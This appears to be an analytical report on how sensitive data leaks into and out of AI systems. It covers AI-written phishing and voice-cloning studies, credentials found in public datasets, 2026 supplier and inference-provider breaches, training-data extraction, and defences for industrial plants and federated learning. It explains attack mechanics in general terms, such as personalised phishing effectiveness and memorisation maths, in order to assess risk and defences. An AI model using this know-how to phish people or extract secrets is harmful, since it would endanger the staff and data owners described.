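Among comparable people, personalised emails were about 1.8 times as effective as generic ones. The emails also differed in topic, so this ratio doesn't measure the effect of personal detail alone. The generic emails were about a password and a staff survey, while the personalised ones were often about conferences or collaborations.

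Personalisation worked worst on the people with the most public information. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and put fewer specific facts in the email, which may explain the result. People with a large public profile clicked on generic emails as often as people with a small one, which suggests that greater caution was not the reason. That comparison is weak, since it rests on ten clicks in each group.

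The writer's skill in using the facts mattered more than the number of facts. A phishing researcher used the same kind of public information to write emails to another 100 people, spending at most seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked. Stronger models could close some of this gap without more data about their targets. Click rates might be higher elsewhere, because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing.

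*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of personal detail more directly. GPT-4o wrote all the emails, using four levels of detail for each of 180 American workers, who then said what they would do with each email. The table shows how often they chose to open the link.

| Details available to the model | Would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
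| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a co-worker's name and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last level differed clearly from the first. The workers had supplied the details themselves and knew the emails were simulated, so their stated intentions may differ from what they would do with a real inbox. Still, the email that named only the workplace persuaded people about three-quarters as often as the most detailed one.

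More detail also gave the model more chances to make mistakes. One participant distrusted an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. But among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest. A company's security team would therefore get fewer warnings about the most convincing emails.

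### Voices

Voice cloning requires even less material from the target than phishing does. Current systems have already learned from other speakers how to pronounce the language, so they need only a short sample of the target's speech to copy the character of the voice.

To measure how close a clone is, researchers often use a network built to verify speakers, as *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) explains. The network turns the real and cloned recordings into two lists of numbers, a and b, and the similarity is

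SIM = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction. Scores from different networks are not directly comparable, so the useful evidence is how a system's score changes as its sample gets longer.

Tests in 2026 found that some systems can clone a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity to the original voice levelled off at 4 seconds and dropped sharply below 2. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports average similarity ratings of 3.87 for 2-second samples and 4.03 for 8-second ones, a small difference given margins of error of about 0.1.

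Other systems benefit from longer samples. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish system, gives similarity scores of 0.56 at 5 seconds and 0.64 to 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. At 60 seconds the system failed, producing speech with a character error rate of 47%. Choosing the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording instead of the first 20 raised similarity from 0.637 to 0.672, so an attacker may gain more from a clear recording than from a long one.

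A better general model can also improve a voice clone more than additional recordings of the target. According to the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), giving the system three clips of a speaker instead of one raised similarity from 0.605 to 0.633. A competing system, OmniVoice, scored 0.729 on the same test with a single clip.

These tests did not measure whether a cloned voice would deceive someone who knows the speaker. A caller with a perfect copy of a manager's voice would also have to say something the manager might say, which again requires knowing a few facts about the manager.

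### What people can still withhold

Withholding data protects a person less than it protects a plant. No general model contains the response times of a particular waterworks' tanks, and learning such details took between 50 minutes and four days of records in the Singapore experiments. The attack may therefore fail if the plant cuts a leak from four days of records to ten minutes. But an attacker can clone a voice from ten seconds of public video, so cutting a ten-minute video to that length doesn't prevent cloning.

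Using a pseudonym may not hide personal facts either. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested how well language models could match anonymous accounts to the people behind them. It estimates by extrapolation that, with a pool of a million candidates, the method would identify about 35% of the accounts, and nine in ten of its matches would be correct.

Withholding some information still helps. Czybik and colleagues could send only generic emails to the 48% of employees for whom their search found nothing. They recommend publishing fewer unnecessary details, but acknowledge that universities and public bodies can't remove staff names and roles. Francia and colleagues' results suggest first withholding details of working relationships and current projects, which had the clearest effect and are harder for an outsider to guess than a job title.

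People can make leaked passwords useless to a guessing model by choosing new passwords unrelated to the old ones. Pal and colleagues built a strength meter, smaller than 3 megabytes, that warns users when a new password is too similar to a leaked one. Czybik and colleagues also recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that guessing the password is not enough to take over an account.

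## How the data gets out

A leaked password usually gives access to one person's account. But companies also use passwords and keys to protect whole archives, so one leaked key can expose years of data about a plant, a model or its users.

An exposed file is one that an outsider could have opened, whether or not anyone did. A thief who copies a dataset may never learn anything from it. The leaks that became public in 2026 include very large exposures, several confirmed thefts, and thieves who tried stolen keys within hours or even seconds. No public account of these leaks describes a thief training a model on the stolen data and then using that model in an attack. Such training would happen on the thief's own computers, where the victim can't see it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody does it.

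### Keys hidden in public datasets

Hugging Face is a website that hosts most of the openly available data for training AI models. In 2026 the company Truffle Security scanned every public dataset there, 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files, for credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that computers accept as proof of identity. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that 6,003 of the datasets contained 221,303 different credentials that still worked.

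People write credentials into code and messages, and dataset makers collect code and messages in bulk. Ayrey traced one key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Other datasets copied it about 18 times, so deleting the original would not have removed the copies.

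Each working credential can open data that its owner never meant to publish. The table shows some of what Truffle found.

| Type of credential | Number | What they open |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud keys for automated services | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Database logins | 8,594 | 3.5 terabytes of data |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | At least 185 terabytes of storage, including 51.7 that the owners had closed to the public |
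| Keys for Slack (company chat) and Mailgun (bulk email) | 5,885 | Workspaces, and the ability to send email in a company's name |
| Tokens for GitHub (software development) | 349 | Source code, which 223 of the tokens can also change |

Many of these stores are worthless to a thief. Half of the databases of the most common type held less than about 3 megabytes, and many had names that suggest tutorials or hobby projects. But the largest held 618 gigabytes, and one login led to a server linked to a US defence contractor. Another login gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

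Truffle checked only whether the credentials worked and how much data they gave access to. It did not read the data or check whether anyone had accessed it before, so its numbers measure how much data was exposed, not how much was stolen.

In 2026, a thief used a published key to steal customers' prompts from Together AI, which runs AI models for other companies. One of the company's own coding agents (AI programs that write software) had put the key into public code by mistake. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the key opened a collection of prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, that the company had kept for testing. Automated scanning found the key and the company withdrew the code, but the thief had already downloaded the prompts. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes them as a subset of those that customers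 submitted in the two months.

The thief searched the prompts for further credentials and tested the ones that turned up. Five were decoys that Dragos had planted. In late November, Together AI was still checking whether the thief had also found real ones. The theft and the attempt to profit from it are therefore certain, but the thief apparently had no interest in the prompts as examples to learn from.

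### Files within a stranger's reach

A company can also expose files without leaking a key, for example by accidentally making a storage folder public. In October 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents. Outsiders may have taken anywhere from none to all of these files.

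Once a thief finds a key in an open file, the owner has very little time to react. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026) describes decoy servers that the security blogger hrbrmstr set up with files that seemed to contain AWS keys. The keys gave no access and set off an alarm when used. Over six days, a thief using six rented machines took 53 of them and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried to run an AI model at the owner's expense.

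The ten seconds are the time between theft and use, not how long an exposed file goes unnoticed. The thief's script requested only files where developers commonly keep keys, so it would have missed a folder of sensor readings. Scripts like this threaten a plant's data mainly because someone else could use the keys they collect to get into its storage.

### A supplier's copy

In October 2026, thieves twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that they took billing information and credentials in the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October. In the second, they attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and reached those machines a day later. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff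 erbeutet* (2026) reports that they got credentials, datasets and incomplete model parameters belonging to some customers.

One of those customers was Notion, whose software companies use for notes and documents. Notion had sent Fireworks some users' conversations with Notion's AI assistant, so that a model could sort them by topic or purpose and companies could see how their staff used AI. A person who typed a question into Notion might never have heard of Fireworks or the company that hosted its machines.

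The thieves had a long head start. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the order of events:

- On 2 November, nine days after the thieves reached the development machines, Fireworks told Notion about a theft that seemed to involve only artificial test data.
- Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the next day, and deleted its data there the day after.
- On 6 November Fireworks warned that the thieves might have reached customer data. It confirmed the final list two days later.
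- Notion told the affected customers on 9 November.

Deleting the data on 4 November prevented further thefts but could not retrieve what the thieves had already copied. KIberblick points out that Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep none of Notion's data. Notion learned only during its investigation that some had remained there. A customer can't easily check such a promise from outside.

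The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. In most of those, the stolen chats had no label showing who wrote them or which company they came from. This makes it harder to imitate a particular employee, because an attacker would first have to work out which chats belong together, but patterns across all the chats and secrets in the text are still visible. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords and keys they had pasted into a chat, and *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the exposed data included keys for other companies' services.

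Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, lost training data through Fireworks. It had given Fireworks a key to a data store that both companies used, and an attacker obtained the key on Fireworks' side. The store held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor's users had allowed it to use for training models. A few of the records still contained credentials. The attacker used them to get into Cursor's internal systems, then planted a malicious add-on where Cursor's users download their software. The add-on was available for about eleven hours, and up to 5,000 people could have received it.

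This case comes closest to a complete chain, because stolen training data led to a confirmed attack on other people. But the attacker needed only the few records that contained credentials. A thief who wanted to train a model would have needed the other records, and Cursor could have removed every credential without making the data much less useful for training.

The thieves wanted keys because they could sell them. Fireworks linked the second breach to a group that resells stolen access to language models. Investigators at Google call this practice LLMjacking, and Greig reports that it has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million before they could stop it. A group that can sell a key the same day has little reason to study the datasets it stole with the key. A later buyer might study them, particularly a state that wants to understand one company.

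### Prompts on their way to a model

Inference providers are companies that run models for others. Many customers reach them through a router, a service that passes each request to one of many providers. The provider normally needs the prompt in readable form so the model can process it, and any company that forwards the request may be able to read it too.

To find out who reads prompts sent to AI services, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and decoy credentials, including AWS keys to an empty account that recorded every attempt to use it. Because each link and credential appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used one must have read that prompt or a copy. Dragos could then look up which service it had sent the prompt to, and under which privacy setting. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless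 leaks*, reports that the experiment uncovered three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

The three breached providers did not know about the intrusions until Dragos told them, although the earliest dated from mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach, in which a thief took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief got every prompt from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos concludes that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) rightly treats this as an interpretation, since nobody has confirmed the cause.

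The thief tried some of the keys within hours and made tens of thousands of requests to AWS with them, searching for stored files and more credentials. Dragos observed the decoys being stolen and used. It infers that the thief almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the provider handled them alongside the decoys.

Some of the prompts stolen in the other two breaches carried a setting called zero data retention, under which a provider should not store prompts after answering them. Moore points out that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. Such an attacker can read prompts while the provider is processing them.

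Other people read the prompts without breaking in. On one marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller of the model, some sellers offered very low prices and recorded everything customers sent. One person on a home connection in France took credentials from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. At least one of those credentials had reached the marketplace through a router that was forwarding requests there without telling its customers.

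Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Opening a link does not prove that the laboratory stored the prompt, since a system might open it while preparing the answer. Stronger evidence of storage came twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, when someone posted its secret link in a workplace chat and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

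None of this shows that anyone trained a model on the prompts. The experiment could not have detected that, because a thief sets off the alarm only by using a key or opening a link. Someone who collected two million prompts only to study how companies write or run their equipment would not have appeared in the results. Dragos' findings therefore give a minimum for the number of outsiders who read prompts, and they are biased towards thieves who want credentials.

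After the report, the router OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that OpenRouter withdrew some of these labels as a precaution, and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has confirmed that they are the three Dragos found breached.

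KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026) summarises incidents described by two providers besides Together AI. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protection and could read requests to one model for about 18 days. At Novita, a routing error sent some customers' requests to the company that had developed the model, where outsiders may have read or stored them, but there was no intruder and no known theft.

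Prompts can carry operational data as well as passwords. If an engineer sent four days of a water-treatment plant's logs to an outside model for analysis, the requests would contain about as much data as Chen and colleagues used to train their model of the plant in Singapore. Anyone who copied those requests could try to build a similar model without entering the plant's network.

### What a trained model can give back

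A model can also leak its training data. Memorisation means a model has stored a piece of that data closely enough to reproduce it. Researchers call it extraction when someone gets the model to reproduce the data.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability that it reproduces a passage of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, after a prompt c is

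P = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, it will reproduce the whole passage less than once in a trillion attempts. At 90% per token, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and at 99%, about 60% of the time. A small increase in each token's probability can therefore turn a passage that nobody could recover into one that the model often repeats word for word.

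Training produces this certainty because it lowers the loss on the examples. A model can lower the loss on an ordinary sentence by learning grammar and common phrases, which it also needs for other sentences. A random key follows no such pattern, so the model can predict it only by memorising it, and each repetition in the training data moves the model closer to doing so. A model might memorise the Brazilian company's key, since a developer who used all the public copies without removing duplicates would train on it about 18 times. Ayrey does not report that any model has reproduced the key.

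An attacker can extract more data by trying repeatedly. If a passage comes out once in 200 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once. A test that asks the model for each passage only once therefore underestimates what a determined attacker could get.

The attacker also has to find a prompt that leads to the passage. A developer can test for memorisation by giving the model the first half of a training document and checking whether it continues with the second half. An outsider without the first half will usually recover less. The attacker then has to tell real records from invented ones, because models also make up plausible text. An attacker can test a stolen key by trying to log in with it, but a made-up row of sensor readings can look just like a real one.

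A company can block answers that repeat its training data word for word, and limit how many questions each customer asks. These measures fail if a thief takes the model, as thieves partly did with some customers' models at Fireworks. Someone with a complete copy can ask it as many questions as they like and calculate P directly for any passage they suspect was in the training data.

Extraction is a slow way to get data for most learning-based attacks, because an attacker who wants general patterns can copy them from the model's ordinary answers. It is more useful to someone who wants one particular record, such as an old password.

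## Keeping data apart

Several of the 2026 leaks were large because a single key or supplier gave access to a whole archive. Segregation means holding data in separate stores, networks or models so that one breach does not expose all of it. It leaves the data unchanged, so it protects the owner only if the part a thief gets is too small or incomplete to use in the attack.

Splitting a dataset into similar pieces often doesn't protect it, because an attacker can learn enough from one piece. In the federated-learning experiment by Li and colleagues, images from three of the 100 participants were enough to build a good surrogate model. A waterworks that splits its second-by-second records into monthly archives has the same problem, since the Singapore researchers needed only four days of records to model their treatment plant.

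Separating different kinds of data can work better. In the simple plant described earlier, suppose that a is 1.2 and that at each step the controller subtracts 0.9 times the current deviation. A thief with both the readings and the commands can work out a. A thief with only the readings sees

X(k+1) = 1.2·X(k) − 0.9·X(k) + W(k) = 0.3·X(k) + W(k),

and can't tell how much of the correction comes from the controller. This thief would expect a deviation to shrink by 70% at every step. If an attacker disabled the controller, it would actually grow by a fifth at every step. But the separation would not prevent false readings, because 0.3 is the only number the thief needs to imitate the plant while its controller is running.

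The plant's own engineers also need both files to model the plant, so the owner has to protect the place where they combine them.

### Zones, buffers and one-way links

Office computers receive email and browse the web, which makes them easier to break into than a plant's controllers. Owners therefore group equipment with similar security needs into network zones and let data pass between zones only along defined paths. Many also put a buffer, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the office and the plant. The plant's data historian sends a copy of its records to a second database there, and office staff read the copy. An intruder in the office network can then attack the copy but has no direct route to the original or to the controllers.

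In January 2026 the NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* advised that every connection should start from inside the plant, so that the plant's boundary has no ports open to incoming connections. A supplier who needs to service a machine should connect to an intermediary in the buffer zone, ideally through a connection that staff switch on only when needed. CISA applies the same idea to AI, encouraging plants to push data out to an AI system rather than give the system lasting access to the plant's network.

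A connection that starts inside the plant still carries replies, and an attacker who takes over the receiving computer might hide something harmful in them. A one-way link, or data diode, physically removes this path. It has a transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other and no hardware for a return signal. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes the usual arrangement, in which the sending unit reads the plant's historian, the receiving unit writes to a replica in the office network or buffer zone, and business software reads the replica.

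The link stops commands from reaching the plant, but it doesn't keep the plant's data secret, because its purpose is to send that data out. A thief who breaks into the replica gets the same readings as one who breaks into the historian. The thief can fit a model to them and rehearse an attack, but needs another way into the plant to carry it out, such as a supplier's connection or an infected laptop. The link also stops attackers in the office network from learning through experiments like those in the second Singapore study, because they can't send test messages to the plant.

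Reversing the link would keep the data in but let commands through. That could suit an archive of secret documents, but it would be dangerous for a waterworks.

One-way links have drawbacks. The owner has to run two databases, and the sender gets no confirmation that a reading arrived, so transmission errors can leave gaps in the replica. If a model in the office predicts that a pump will fail, the warning has to reach the plant by telephone or some other channel. Suppliers can't service machines over the link either. A plant that keeps a second, two-way connection for them gives attackers a route around the one-way link.

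Zones can fail because of a path missing from the network diagram. The NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link deep inside a plant, which an outsider within range could use. Other paths lead to other companies. In *Principles of operational technology cyber security* (2024), Australia's cyber-security centre, ASD's ACSC, notes that an electricity transmission company may have links to generators, distributors and other transmission companies. An intruder can use a link to a 2-gigawatt power station or a link to a 5-megawatt solar farm, although the first matters more for reliability.

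A bigger weakness for secrecy is that much of the data is already outside the plant. According to ASD's ACSC, attackers can often get all the data they need without entering the plant's network. Suppliers and consultants may have copies, and engineers may have emailed files to outside experts. A discarded controller may still contain its program, and antivirus software may send suspicious files to its maker for analysis. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping critical data in a protected store, separate from the office network and the internet, with an alert when someone views or copies it. It also asks whether staff have workable tools, because people who can't do their jobs within the rules tend to save copies elsewhere.

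Separation also makes analysis harder. CISA lists "data silos" among the obstacles to using AI in plants, because the data sits in separate networks and in different manufacturers' proprietary formats. Moving the data takes network capacity too. In CISA's example of a model that predicts generator failures, data collection must not use more than 80% of the available bandwidth.

A plant can avoid exporting some data by running the model on site. CISA notes that predictive models typically run close to the machines, and that some modern controllers can run small ones. Language models are more likely to run in the business network, on data exported from the plant. Running a model on site keeps the readings away from the business network and cloud companies, but the plant needs its own computers and someone who can maintain the model. Some devices with built-in AI don't work without an internet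 connection, so CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product needs one.

### Stores, keys and the people who use them

Within a network, an owner can limit who opens which data. The first step is to classify the data by sensitivity. The US NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. This is sensible because a model's answers reveal patterns in its data. However, a contractor without access to the sensor archive would then also lose access to the failure forecasts.

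Access by need gives each person and program only the data their task requires. In a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving separate identities to the programs that train, run and monitor a model, and limiting each to particular datasets. An intruder who takes over the program that runs the model can then read the questions it receives but not the training archive. The training program is the weak point because it has to read the whole training set. An intruder who controls that program or an administrator's account can read the whole set too.

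Encryption at rest scrambles stored data, so a thief who takes a disk or a backup can't read it. Encryption in transit scrambles data as it moves between computers, which stops an eavesdropper like the one who learned a power grid from its measurements. Neither stops an intruder with a valid login, because the system decrypts the data for any authorised account. Using a different key for each data store limits what a thief can open with one stolen key. Cursor could have lost less if the key it gave Fireworks had opened only the data that Fireworks needed. Encryption is harder to add to old plants. The NCSC warns that unsupported products may not handle modern cryptographic standards.

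Keeping records for only a short time limits how much a thief can take at once. If a plant's replica keeps only the last seven days, one theft yields seven days of records. That is still more than the four days used in Singapore. An intruder who stays for months can also copy each week's records before the owner deletes them, so retention limits work best with monitoring that finds intruders quickly.

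They can also make legitimate analysis impossible. CISA's generator model is meant to warn of failures 30 days ahead, so it has to be trained on sensor readings and repair records from before past failures. A store that keeps seven days of data can't hold the 30 days before even one failure. The owner could keep the long archive offline and give the office only recent records, but engineers would have to bring the archive back each time they retrained the model.

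When a company deletes data, it has to erase the drives properly before reusing or discarding them. One method the NSA recommends is cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data unreadable. This does not affect a supplier's unencrypted copy or a model that has already learned from the data.

A company that develops a model usually has three collections: the training data, a smaller set of test data for measuring the model's accuracy, and live logs of what the model does in use. Keeping them in separate stores means a thief who breaks into one doesn't get the others. Test data can be more useful to a thief than its size suggests. It usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a thief can use it to train a surrogate model. It also consists of records the model did not learn from, which an attacker needs to calibrate a membership inference attack.

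Live logs need the same protection as the other two collections because they may contain credentials and often become the next round of training data. The NSA says that new data and user feedback should meet the same security standards as the original training data. It also advises against overlap between training and test data, but its stated reason is accurate measurement. A company can follow that advice and still store both sets in the same folder.

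### Secrecy and tampering in the official guidance

Much official guidance on "data security" is about preventing attackers from changing data, and the measures it recommends may do nothing to stop theft. The table sorts the NSA's main recommendations by what they protect against.

| Recommendation | Protects against theft | Protects against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Classify data and control access | Yes | Yes |
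| Process data in secure enclaves | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypt data and use certified storage | Yes | Partly |
| Erase drives before reuse | Yes | No |
| Mask data, add noise or train on separate local datasets | Yes | No |
| Compute a fingerprint (hash) of each file | No | Yes |
| Sign datasets and every later change | No | Yes |
| Keep a record of where data came from | No | Yes |

Hashes help protect against poisoning. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the pictures there. The NSA reports that effective poisoning by this method would cost an attacker about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A developer who compares each downloaded picture with a hash from the original list will notice the replacement. But signing a dataset doesn't stop a thief from copying it, and the thief can use the signature to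 confirm that the data is genuine.

Making tampering visible can conflict with limiting theft. To expose tampering, the NSA recommends a database that only allows additions, so that every change leaves the earlier version in place. An owner worried about theft would want to delete those earlier versions. The NSA acknowledges that owners may need to delete material that is no longer relevant, but it leaves the choice to them.

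CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants tells owners to find out where their training data is, who can read it, and whether suppliers have access from the cloud or from abroad. It advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, particularly those that outside companies host, and recommends contracts that say how suppliers may use operational data. It also advises keeping a human involved in decisions that control machinery, but the purpose is to prevent a faulty or compromised model from causing physical harm, not to keep data secret.

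NIST's outline comes closest to addressing learning-based attacks. It warns that stolen information about a model can help attackers develop more sophisticated attacks, and recommends extra controls to stop that information from leaving. One of its two examples is a maintenance model trained on a company's private sensor data. It also lists system partitioning and information fragmentation among other controls it might include.

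However, the outline applies the extra controls against data theft only after training, on the assumption that ordinary IT measures may prevent theft during development. That assumption looks weak, because training data is valuable to an attacker before the model is finished, and attackers reached Cursor's training records through a supplier.

NIST planned to publish a full draft by mid-2026 and the final version in 2027. On 20 October 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The most recent change was to the project's name, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

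### Processing data in an enclave

A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so an intruder who controls the computer can read the data then. A secure enclave is a protected area where a program can run while the processor blocks access by all other software, including the operating system. Data stays encrypted outside the processor, which decrypts it only for the program inside the enclave.

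Before sending any data, the owner asks for proof that the right program is running. The processor returns a signed description of the program, and the owner releases the decryption key only if the description and signature are correct. An enclave can therefore protect a company's prompts or sensor records from a cloud provider's staff, and from an intruder who has taken over the rest of the server.

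This protection works only if it is switched on and the customer checks it. The server breached at Phala, for example, was running without its full protection. An enclave also doesn't control what the program inside reveals. If the program answers anyone's questions, an attacker can still copy the model through its answers.

Someone with physical access to the server is harder to stop. In 2025, researchers defeated enclaves on Intel and AMD processors by placing cheap hardware between the processor and its memory. Some of these attacks recovered the keys that sign the proof, and anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected. Enclaves therefore protect customers better against hackers on the internet than against the people running the data centre.

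Enclaves also slow programs down, because the processor has to encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on its way back. A program that does long calculations on a little data slows down less than one that keeps moving large amounts of data in and out of the enclave.

### Training without collecting the data

Federated learning, the method in Li and colleagues' experiment, leaves the records with their owners. In each round, a coordinator averages the participants' updates, which are changes to the model's parameters, and applies the average to the shared model. An attacker who breaks into the coordinator therefore finds no stored records.

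The updates can reveal the records, however. Suppose several plants jointly fit the rule pressure = a × speed + b, starting with a = 0.002 and b = 0. One plant has a record of 3.2 bar at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The rule predicts 3.0 bar, so its error, the prediction minus the true value, is −0.2. If training minimises the squared error, the plant calculates its update from two numbers:

- for b, 2 × error = −0.4;
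- for a, 2 × error × speed = −600.

A coordinator who receives these numbers can recover the complete record. Dividing −600 by −0.4 gives the speed, 1,500. The error is half of −0.4, or −0.2, so the true pressure was 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2 bar.

If the plant averages the numbers over 100 records, the coordinator still gets only two numbers and can't work out 100 speeds and pressures from them. But a neural network's update may contain millions of numbers, so averaging over a few records hides much less.

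The NSA recommends combining federated learning with secure multi-party computation, in which participants calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In a simple version, two plants secretly agree on a random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update by itself then looks random, but the number cancels out when the coordinator adds the updates. The coordinator learns only the total, as long as neither plant reveals the random number. The NSA warns that privacy techniques can require too much computation to be practical.

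Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) note in *FlexOlmo* that few developers use federated learning for language models, because keeping all participants in step takes substantial resources and the resulting models perform worse. They add that it remains open to privacy attacks through the exchanged updates. Federated learning also gives little protection for population-level patterns, since the finished model contains the patterns from everyone's data and every participant may receive a copy.

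### An ensemble that leaves out the model that knows

A company can also keep data apart by training separate models, for example one for each of its factories. Someone who steals one model then learns about only one factory, and can extract memorised records only from that factory's data. But each model has less data to learn from. If five similar factories have each had four bearing failures, a joint model can learn from twenty examples, while a separate model has only four.

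*MIAShield* (Jarin and Eshete, 2023) protects individual records from membership inference by splitting the training data into non-overlapping parts and training one model on each. When someone sends a query, the system checks whether it matches a training record. If it does, the system excludes the model trained on that record and the others vote, so the answer still draws on most of the data. If nothing matches, all the models vote.

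Suppose a hospital splits its scans into five parts and trains one model on each. If an attacker submits a patient's scan from the third part, models 1, 2, 4 and 5 produce the answer. None of them was trained on that scan, so their answer is about as confident as it would be for a new one.

The check has to recognise records that an attacker has altered slightly. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so an attacker could easily get past a check based on it. The best version of MIAShield uses a perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking images similar values.

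Jarin and Eshete tested this version on three image collections. The table compares its accuracy on new images with the accuracy of a single model trained on all the data. It also gives the score of the most successful of four attacks that used only the label the model chose. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

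| Image collection | Parts | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, MIAShield | Attack score, one model | Attack score, MIAShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69.7% | 68.6% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 39.5% | 41.1% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue from cancer patients) | 4 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The single CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 98.9% of its training images but only 69.7% of new ones, which made training images easy to spot. With MIAShield, accuracy was 67.9% on training images and 68.6% on new ones. Three other attacks that used the models' confidence scores also did little better than guessing. In the same tests, training with differential privacy reduced accuracy by about 14 to 25 percentage points.

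The accuracy comparison is probably biased in MIAShield's favor on the first two collections. Models trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 were right only 57% of the time on average, so the researchers added shifted, rotated and flipped copies of the images, which raised the average to 65%. They describe this step only for the ensemble, but it might have helped a single model too, and it may explain why the ensemble did better on CIFAR-100. On CH-MNIST the extra copies did not help and the researchers left them out, so the 2.2-point loss there better reflects how much splitting the data reduces accuracy.

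The attack scores are averages, which can hide a few badly exposed records. Jarin and Eshete did not try the likelihood-ratio test, which examines one record at a time and could find them. They did consider an attacker who measures the system's response time, because a search takes longer when there is no match. Shuffling the fingerprints and adding random delays hid this difference.

MIAShield also creates a new secret to protect, a list of fingerprints of all its training records. A thief who gets the list can check whether a given scan is on it without querying the model. Someone who steals the separate models can query each one directly. The ensemble still gives accurate answers, so a competitor can copy it as before. For this limited protection, the owner must run four or five models for every query instead of one.

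### FlexOlmo

Organisations can also use separate models to combine what is learned from their data without sharing the data itself. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, does this with a mixture-of-experts design. At each layer of such a model, a router chooses which of several smaller networks, called experts, process each token.

Developers normally train the experts and the router together, which requires all the data in one place. Shi and colleagues avoid this in three steps.

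1. They train a model on public data and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a new expert and trains it on private data, alongside the public expert, which stays fixed. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public one, the new experts also work with each other.
3. Each owner hands over the finished expert and a list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text it suits. The developer combines them into one model without seeing the private data.

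If the data owners agree to pick out public documents that resemble their private ones, the developer can also use these public documents to adjust the router.

Shi and colleagues tested a version with four experts, one each for general web text, mathematics, educational text and code. The last three datasets stood in for private data. The table shows average scores on 24 tasks, with the mathematics and code scores listed separately.

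| Model | All tasks | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Best earlier way of combining separate models | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Pooled data, same computing as FlexOlmo but half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
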